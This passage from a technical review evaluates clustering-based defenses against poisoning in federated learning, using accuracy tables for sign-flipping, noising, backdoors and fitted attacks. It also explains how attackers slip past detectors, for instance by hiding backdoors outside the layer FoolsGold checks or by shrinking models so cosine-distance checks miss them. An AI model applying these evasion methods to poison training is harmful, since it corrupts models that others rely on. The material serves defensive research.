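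MUDGUARD, a system by Wang and colleagues, does not require the server to choose which group to trust. The server averages each group separately and sends each group its own model, so a malicious majority trains a bad model for itself. Across several untargeted attacks, including random Gaussian updates, they report accuracy averaging about 0.8 points below that of attack-free training. However, honest clients in different groups stop learning from one another, and an honest client placed in the malicious group receives the malicious model. An operator who wants to release a single model must still decide which group to trust.

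Even when most clients in a federation are honest, the server can pick a mostly malicious sample for a round. The table gives the chance that at least half of the clients in a round are malicious if the server picks them at random from a large federation.

| Malicious share of the federation | 20 clients picked | 50 clients picked |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | Under 0.001% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
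| 40% | 24% | 10% |

If 30% of all clients are malicious and the server picks 20 at random each round, attackers make up at least half of the picked clients about once in 21 rounds. One such round can ruin the model if the defense doesn't also limit the length of updates, so picking more clients per round is a simple precaution.

### Rounds without an attack

A defense that always splits clients into two groups and discards one will reject honest clients even when nobody attacks, and how many it rejects depends on the clustering algorithm. If the clients' values on some feature follow a bell curve, k-means splits them near the middle, so the server discards almost half of them. Agglomerative clustering with average linkage tends to split off only one or two unusual clients.

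The loss in average accuracy can be small. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without attackers, a plain average reached 82.03% on CIFAR-10, DPFLA 81.52% and FLGuardian 81.40%. EnCAgg, which they designed partly to avoid discarding honest updates, reached 81.57%, classifying only five more test images per 10,000 correctly than DPFLA.

The accuracy loss grows when clients' data differ. In Li and colleagues' experiments without attackers, ClippedClustering finished half a point below a plain average on IID data with 50 training steps, and 4.3 points below on strongly non-IID data with single gradients. ClippedClustering also shortens long updates, which may account for part of that difference.

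MESAS may split the clients even in attack-free rounds, though Krauß and Dmitrienko expect it not to, because it splits them only after a suspicious test result. One of its checks flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Among 20 honest values that follow a bell curve, at least one lies that far out about 1% of the time. On a network with 18 layers, MESAS makes this check 114 times per pass, so it should raise about one false alarm per pass. A stricter significance threshold doesn't help, because this check doesn't use one.

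The attack experiments on MESAS could hardly have revealed this problem. Once MESAS has removed nine attackers, only 11 clients remain, and the most extreme of 11 values can barely be three standard deviations from the mean. Running MESAS on 20 honest clients for a few hundred rounds would show how often it rejects honest clients.

### How often do honest clients get rejected?

Krauß and Dmitrienko's tests on IID data give some measured rates.

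| Defense | Attack | Honest clients rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MESAS | Sign-flipping or noising | 0 of 11 |
| MESAS | Training on randomly relabeled images | 1 of 11 |
| MESAS | Backdoor with a trigger blended into the whole image | 5 of 11 |
| MESAS | Backdoor whose poisoned images keep their correct labels | 9 of 11 |
| Plain HDBSCAN | Sign-flipping | 0 of 11 |
| Plain HDBSCAN | Backdoor with a small pattern of pixels | 9 of 11 |

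Plain HDBSCAN also accepted all nine attackers in its worst test, so its decisions were almost the exact reverse of the correct ones. MESAS's worst case was less serious, because it still rejected every attacker. Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute this case to one honest client with an unusual model. That client and the nine attackers made up half of the clients in the round, so the ordinary clients had no majority.

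The zeros for sign-flipping and noising come from attacks that were easy to detect. SignGuard rejected roughly a quarter of the honest gradients when attackers flipped theirs without scaling them.

Rejecting honest clients does more harm when the data is non-IID, because the clients most likely to be rejected are those with data the others lack. Suppose three of 20 honest clients hold all the pictures of trucks, so their updates look unusual. A defense that rejects these three in every round still labels 17 of the 20 clients correctly, a detection accuracy of 85%. The model never learns to recognize trucks, but if they are one of ten equally common classes, its overall accuracy could still be as high as 90%.

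EnCAgg uses its artificial stepping-stone points to recover such clients. When Zhang and colleagues removed the generator that makes these points, the results on news recommendation fell by only about 0.1 points. Either few honest clients needed recovering, or losing them barely changes an average over all users. Measuring accuracy for the rejected clients' own users would show which explanation is right.

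### Honest clients that add noise for privacy

An honest client that adds Gaussian noise to its update for differential privacy looks just like a model noiser.

Qi, Wang and Huang show in *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning* how an attacker can exploit the noise that clients add for privacy. In their setup, the noise makes an honest update about 100 times as long. A malicious client leaves out the noise and multiplies its update by 100 instead, so its length looks normal. The noise leaves the honest updates pointing in unrelated directions, while the malicious ones still resemble one another and appear to lie at the center of all the updates.

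They tested this with a backdoor, 100 clients with non-IID data and 15% of them malicious. The results on MNIST were as follows.

| Defense | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.51% | 99.84% |
| Krum | 9.97% | 83.29% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.80% | 100.00% |
| Robust-DPFL | 97.43% | 0.39% |
| Perfect removal of the attackers | 98.44% | 0.20% |

Krum and Multi-Krum, which favor updates with close neighbors, did worse than no defense.

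The same trick would make sign-flipping much stronger. If 15% of the clients send flipped updates enlarged 100 times, the average update is multiplied by 0.85 − 15 = −14.15, so the model moves backward about 14 times as fast as it normally moves forward. Shortening long updates to the median length wouldn't help, because the honest updates are just as long.

Robust-DPFL, Qi and colleagues' own defense, averages all the entries of each update and takes the absolute value. Random noise mostly cancels out in this average, while an enlarged update still has a large average. The server then splits the clients into two groups by running k-means on these values and rejects the group with the larger ones. This should also catch enlarged flipped updates, since flipping changes only the sign. But k-means always forms two groups here, so the server rejects honest clients in rounds without an attack.

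Clustering has almost no chance of finding a malicious client that flips its update and then adds the same privacy noise as everyone else. With noise 100 times as long as the update, a true similarity of 0.5 shrinks to 0.00005, while chance produces similarities of about 0.0003 in a network with 11 million parameters. This attack does no more damage than a plain flip, which reduces each round's progress by 30% when 15% of clients are malicious. A model noiser who adds no more noise than the honest clients is just as hard to detect but does no extra harm.

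Privacy noise can reduce accuracy more than either attack. With the noise, Qi and colleagues' model reached only 36.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with every attacker removed. Without it, a model with no defense against the backdoor reached 68.4%.

### When the server sees only sums

Secure aggregation leaves the server with no individual updates to cluster. Two systems try to restore some protection without exposing the updates.

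*ClusterGuard* (Zhao, Wan and Guan) assigns clients to small "clusters" at random rather than by similarity, and uses secure aggregation within each one. All the clients contribute to the random draw, so neither the server nor an attacker can choose which clients are grouped together. The server trains its own model on 500 trusted examples, compares each cluster's average update with the update from that model, and drops clusters that differ too much in direction or in their largest entry.

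When the server rejects a bad group, it rejects the honest members too, because it can't tell which member is to blame. If 20% of the clients are malicious and groups have four members, an honest client has a 51% chance of being in a group with no attackers. With ten members, the chance is 13%. Larger groups protect privacy better because each client is hidden among more others, so protecting privacy conflicts with keeping honest clients.

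Groups that mix honest clients and attackers are also harder to judge. ClusterGuard's experiments flipped the attackers' updates and doubled their size. In a group of four with one such attacker, the average keeps a quarter of the honest progress and still points roughly the right way, so the direction check may accept it. With two attackers, the average points backward. Noise is easier to detect. The attackers' noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 per parameter, and even the quarter of it that remains after averaging with three honest clients is far larger than an ordinary update.

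Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks on three image datasets with non-IID data and 20% malicious clients, and report that ClusterGuard beat Krum, the median and two other defenses. They also varied the group size under label-flipping, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 65.39% with groups of three to 62.09% with groups of ten. With 60 clients in that test, groups of ten would have included an attacker-free group in only about half the rounds. The server must often have accepted groups containing attackers, and the honest members diluted the attack.

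MUDGUARD clusters updates by similarity. Each client splits its update into random-looking pieces and sends one to each of several servers. The servers then compute the clusters together without seeing any update. This works as long as fewer than half the servers are malicious. Wang and colleagues measured the resources used in one round with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| System | Time per round | Data sent per round |
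|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 24 seconds | 758 MB |
| MUDGUARD, first version | 95 seconds | 16,331 MB |
| MUDGUARD, optimized | 48 seconds | 5,909 MB |

Even the optimized version sends almost eight times as much data. Hospitals with good connections could probably accept that, but it would be a serious obstacle for phones. ClusterGuard is lighter, and Zhao and colleagues found it more than twice as fast as the classic secure aggregation protocol. However, the largest network they tested had 160,856 parameters, about a seventieth of ResNet-18, and each client's computing time grows with model size.

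### More clients and larger models

Defenses that compare every pair of clients need more computation as more clients join a round. A round with n clients has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 clients, 1,225 for 50 and 499,500 for 1,000. Each comparison also takes longer with a larger model. Krauß and Dmitrienko timed several defenses on 20 clients training a ResNet-18.

| Method | Time per round |
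|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.12 seconds |
| FoolsGold | 0.14 seconds |
| Plain HDBSCAN | 7.57 seconds |
| FLAME | 7.92 seconds |
| MESAS | 24.37 seconds |
| Auror | 12 hours |

FoolsGold is fast because it compares only the output layer. Auror is slow because it runs k-means separately on millions of parameters.

If plain HDBSCAN's running time grew in proportion to the number of client pairs, it would take about 49 seconds for 50 clients and five and a half hours for 1,000. A better program could do much of the pairwise comparison as one large matrix multiplication, which GPUs handle quickly. Large federations also pick only a small number of clients per round, so the number of pairs is rarely the main obstacle. MUDGUARD scales less well because its computation grows with the cube of the number of clients.

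Memory may become a problem sooner. A ResNet-18 update takes up about 44 MB, so 50 of them fit easily on one machine. A full update for a language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 50 would need 700 GB.

Few tests use language models. MESAS labeled every client correctly when Krauß and Dmitrienko tried it on DistilBERT, a text model with about 66 million parameters. But the attack was a backdoor, not sign-flipping or model-noising, and DistilBERT is roughly a hundredth the size of a seven-billion-parameter model.

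Clients that fine-tune a large language model often save memory by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. LoRA, a common method, adds the product of two thin matrices, B × A, to a weight matrix. Clustering these small updates takes little compute, but sign-flipping affects them differently. If a malicious client flips the signs of both matrices, the minus signs cancel and its own model works as well as before. A defense that tests each client's model on trusted data, such as loss-based clustering, would therefore miss the attack. But if the server averages the A and B matrices separately and nine of 20 clients have flipped theirs, each average shrinks to about a tenth and their product to about a hundredth, erasing nearly everything the add-on had learned. Comparing the matrices by direction should still reveal the attack. These predictions follow from the arithmetic and would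 be easy to test in an experiment.

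## Is success against these two attacks good evidence that a defense works?

Sign-flipping and model noising are easy tests for a defense because the malicious clients make the same change whatever defense the server uses and do nothing to hide it. A defense can catch both attacks and still fail against attackers who keep their updates close to honest ones, or even against other simple attacks.

### Clustering against label flipping and backdoors

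In the attacked CIFAR-10 round from Krauß and Dmitrienko, plain HDBSCAN clustering classified all 20 clients correctly under parameter flipping, but only two correctly when the nine malicious clients instead trained on randomly relabeled images. With the relabeled images, the resulting model scored 53.99%, compared with 57.03% without a defense. An average of the nine malicious models alone scored 52.55%, so the server had probably kept mostly malicious clients.

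Clustering scored 10% again when the malicious clients planted a backdoor by adding a small pattern of pixels to a tenth of their images. The table shows the percentage of images with the trigger that the global model gave the attacker's chosen label, for six backdoors in the same round.

| Backdoor | No defense | Plain HDBSCAN | FLAME | FoolsGold | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 42.94 | 74.62 | 79.17 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
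| Pixel pattern on correctly labeled images | 38.92 | 1.85 | 77.12 | 1.85 | 3.71 |
| Cars in front of a striped background | 60.00 | 60.00 | 60.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One airline's planes labeled as trucks | 6.63 | 16.35 | 18.87 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| One class relabeled as another | 49.20 | 65.60 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 3.58 | 67.67 | 5.52 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Plain clustering and FLAME each made four of the six backdoors stronger than they were with no defense. Krauß and Dmitrienko count a backdoor as successful above 60%, so the pixel pattern failed against plain averaging but succeeded against both defenses. The malicious models had all learned the same trigger, which probably made them more alike than the honest ones. When the server accepts the malicious models and rejects honest ones, fewer honest models remain to dilute the backdoor.

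How well a defense detected noising did not predict how well it stopped backdoors. FLAME caught every noised client but let several backdoors through, while FoolsGold caught no noised clients but removed all six backdoors.

FoolsGold failed against attackers who knew how it worked. It compares only the output layer, so Krauß and Dmitrienko had the malicious clients submit a benign output layer and hide the backdoor in other layers. In a test with more poisoned images, this raised the backdoor's success rate from 1.85% to 63.54%, the same as with no defense. MESAS still held it to 1.95%. When the researchers tried to defeat MESAS too, their malicious clients imitated honest ones on four of its six measures, but MESAS detected them with the other two. However, the researchers designed both MESAS and the attackers, and an outsider might find a better attack.

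### Attacks fitted to honest updates

A fitted attack uses the honest updates, or an estimate of them, to calculate how much a malicious update can differ from them without standing out. It keeps the update's length and direction close to those of honest updates and relies on small errors that add up over many rounds.

Two early examples, both from 2019, are the "A Little Is Enough" attack described earlier and inner-product manipulation, the coordinated form of sign-flipping from *Fall of Empires*. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, compared both with a simpler attack they call "bit-flipping". In their study, this means that each malicious client flips the signs of its own gradient, which is plain update flipping, rather than reversing the individual bits of a number. Khan and colleagues list bit-flipping and sign-flipping as separate attacks.

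The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under three robust combining rules, with IID data and five malicious clients out of 25. Under a plain average, sign-flipping would leave (20 − 5)/25, or 60%, of the progress made without an attack. Özfatura and colleagues designed the ROP attack themselves.

| Rule | Update flipping | Inner-product manipulation | A Little Is Enough | ROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping | 80.84% | 68.33% | 36.89% | 22.79% |
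| Geometric median | 87.85% | 58.58% | 31.90% | 37.80% |
| Trimmed mean | 79.95% | 85.00% | 49.64% | 60.70% |

With a single malicious client, most attacks left accuracy near 87%. Relative to that level, sign-flipping lowered accuracy by at most about seven points, while "A Little Is Enough" lowered it by 37 to 55 points.

Fitted attacks were not always stronger. Inner-product manipulation did less damage than flipping against the trimmed mean. The gap also narrowed in some tests where clients used momentum, sending a running average of their recent gradients. Momentum makes honest clients' updates more alike, so malicious updates are harder to hide. With moderate momentum, centered clipping scored 82.32% under flipping, 86.28% under inner-product manipulation and 80.09% under "A Little Is Enough", but only 46.15% under ROP.

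The "A Little Is Enough" attack does its damage by repeating nearly the same error each round. Özfatura and colleagues found that its changes in consecutive rounds had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.94. When they reversed the change every other round, the errors canceled and the model trained normally. A one-round test, like the one Krauß and Dmitrienko used for sign-flipping and noising, would therefore miss most of the harm from this kind of attack.

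ROP pushes the model roughly at right angles to its recent direction. In one test without momentum, the malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with the previous round's combined update, while the honest ones averaged −0.03. A server that judged updates by their similarity to the previous combined update, as SignGuard-Sim can, would have rated the attackers as more normal than the honest clients.

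The attackers in these tests could predict the honest clients' gradients, which is a strong assumption. But Özfatura and colleagues report that ROP was also quite effective using only information the server sends to every client.

### An attack that defeats clustering defenses

None of those three rules clusters clients. *XFED* tests several defenses that do, using an attack in which malicious clients don't communicate and don't know which defense the server uses. Each malicious client moves the values it sends toward zero by a limited amount. In the "equal" version, every value moves by the same amount, and in the "proportional" version, larger values move further.

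The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients. In PoisonedFL, an attack from 2024, the attacker creates fake clients instead of hijacking real ones.

| Defense | A Little Is Enough | PoisonedFL | XFED, equal | XFED, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.92 | 62.36 | 76.54 | 76.54 |
| ClippedClustering | 6.61 | 5.57 | 7.15 | 63.21 |
| SignGuard | 4.50 | 7.23 | 14.02 | 28.42 |
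| FreqFed | 8.31 | 5.34 | 15.11 | 29.86 |
| FLAME | 62.15 | 8.85 | 10.28 | 67.53 |
| FLTrust | 8.67 | 6.07 | 4.23 | 8.77 |

ClippedClustering, FreqFed and FLAME defended well against PoisonedFL, losing less than 12 points in all eight combinations of dataset and model. But they lost between 20 and 81 points against the proportional version of XFED. FLTrust, which has its own trusted data, never lost more than nine points.

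The difference may arise because a proportional push doesn't change a model's direction. By the paper's definitions, the client alters its whole trained model, so the push multiplies every parameter by the same number, slightly below one. A defense that computes cosine distances between whole models, as FLAME and FreqFed do in their published algorithms, therefore cannot detect it. In the earlier example with 20 clients, the cosine distance from an honest model is 1.995 for a model with flipped parameters but only 0.005 for a slightly shrunken one, the same as for another honest model.

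Parameter flipping pushes the global model toward zero in one enormous step, while this attack does so in many small ones. A defense can therefore detect 100% of parameter flipping and miss this attack completely.

The equal version does change a model's direction, and on MNIST FLAME lost three points to it and FreqFed lost six, compared with 79 and 81 for the proportional version. But the pattern has exceptions, such as one other setting where FLAME lost about 50 points to both versions.

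If this explanation is right, the server could expose the attack by subtracting the global model before comparing clients. Suppose each attacker in the example moves its model a distance of 2 toward zero. The attackers' updates have a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with one another and 0.19 with honest updates, so they form an obvious group. ClippedClustering and SignGuard normally compare updates or gradients, and their large losses suggest that the tests gave them whole models instead. Someone could check this in the public code. The tests also left out plain sign-flipping, which would have been a useful comparison.

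### Problems with how researchers test defenses

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defenses for federated learning and identified six common problems.

| Problem | How common it is | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset is too easy | About 30% rely on MNIST | Use harder datasets, including text |
| Clients have similar data | About 50% use IID data | Use real federated data or uneven splits |
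| The training method is slow | About 40% send single gradients | Use faster methods such as FedAvg |
| The federation is small | Only 24% test federations of many devices | Test at scale and count the costs |
| The attacks are simple | About 40% | Use strong attacks, including ones fitted to the defense |
| Only overall accuracy is reported | Only 4% evaluate individual clients | Report accuracy per client and per class |

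Their examples of simple attacks include sign-flipping, random Gaussian values and label flipping. Plain clustering failed on random relabeling, which shows that some of these attacks are harder to detect than others.

The result can depend on the dataset. With 20% malicious clients and a fitted attack, the trimmed mean lost almost no accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Overall accuracy can also hide damage. When Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, an attacked model scored 48% overall but averaged only 27% across the classes.

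Unlike most of the other problems, which make a defense look better, slow training makes it look worse than it would with a faster method, because attackers have more rounds to do damage.

Khan and colleagues also built an attack against FLDetector, a defense that predicts each client's next update from its history and uses k-means to group clients by how wrong the predictions were. The attackers kept their updates close to the predictions. With 20% malicious clients and FedAvg, FLDetector missed every attacker on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10 it missed two-thirds of them and wrongly flagged 17% of the honest clients.

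### Why sign-flipping and noising are still worth testing

A defense that fails against an attacker who isn't trying to avoid detection is unlikely to stop one who is. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's test, parameter flipping, a simple attack, was enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing under plain averaging, clipping, the trimmed mean and the median.

Simple attacks also make it easier to compare defenses fairly, because researchers can run the same attack against every defense. They have to redesign a fitted attack for each one. If a defense withstands a fitted attack, the defense may be strong, or the researchers may not have found the attack that would defeat it.

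The two attacks also resemble ordinary software and hardware faults, which a server should handle even if it never faces an attacker. But the usual assumption of an honest majority may fail with such faults, because one bad software release could affect most clients at once.

The test still has to be hard enough to harm a model without a defense. In Özfatura and colleagues' tests with moderate momentum, accuracy under the three rules in the earlier table was 86% to 87% with one flipping client in 25, but only 38% to 41% with 12. With 12 flipping clients, a plain average would keep only (13 − 12)/25, or 4%, of the honest progress. A good score against one flipping client is no evidence that a defense works, because there was hardly any damage to prevent.

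### How many malicious clients are realistic?

In most of these experiments, at least a fifth of the clients are malicious, which may be far too many to be realistic for a federation of phones. Khan and colleagues simulated a language task with about 300,000 users of the website Stack Overflow, where an attacker would have to hijack about 60,000 devices to reach 20%. A fitted attack did serious damage at that share, but at low shares it had no effect on a plain average. They give the threshold for an effect as 5% in one place and 2% in another.

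Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result differs from that of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found a ten-point loss on FEMNIST with only 0.01% of clients malicious. The difference suggests that the share of malicious clients that a plain average can safely tolerate depends heavily on the task. Where a plain average is already safe, a clustering defense could do more harm than good by rejecting honest clients.

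*XFED* defends the 20% figure differently, arguing that malware acting independently on each device is more realistic than coordinating hijacked devices or using fake clients. It cites real malware campaigns as precedents. In a federation of a million devices, an attacker would need 200,000 of them, and coordinating that many would be expensive and easy to notice. Fake clients don't require hijacking devices, but they have to get past identity checks. Independent malware needs no coordination, but the attacker still has to infect 200,000 devices.

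The argument also supports testing the two simple attacks. *XFED* claims to be the first study of model poisoning without communication between attackers, but sign-flipping and independent noising already fit its definition. Malware could carry out either attack using only what is on the device.

The paper concedes that breaking into several well-protected organizations in a small federation of hospitals or banks would be extremely difficult, yet seven of its eight main tests simulate small federations with 20% malicious clients. A single compromised member seems more plausible, and Özfatura and colleagues tested one malicious client in 25. Without momentum, centered clipping scored 86.82% when that client flipped its gradients and 60.40% when it used the ROP attack.
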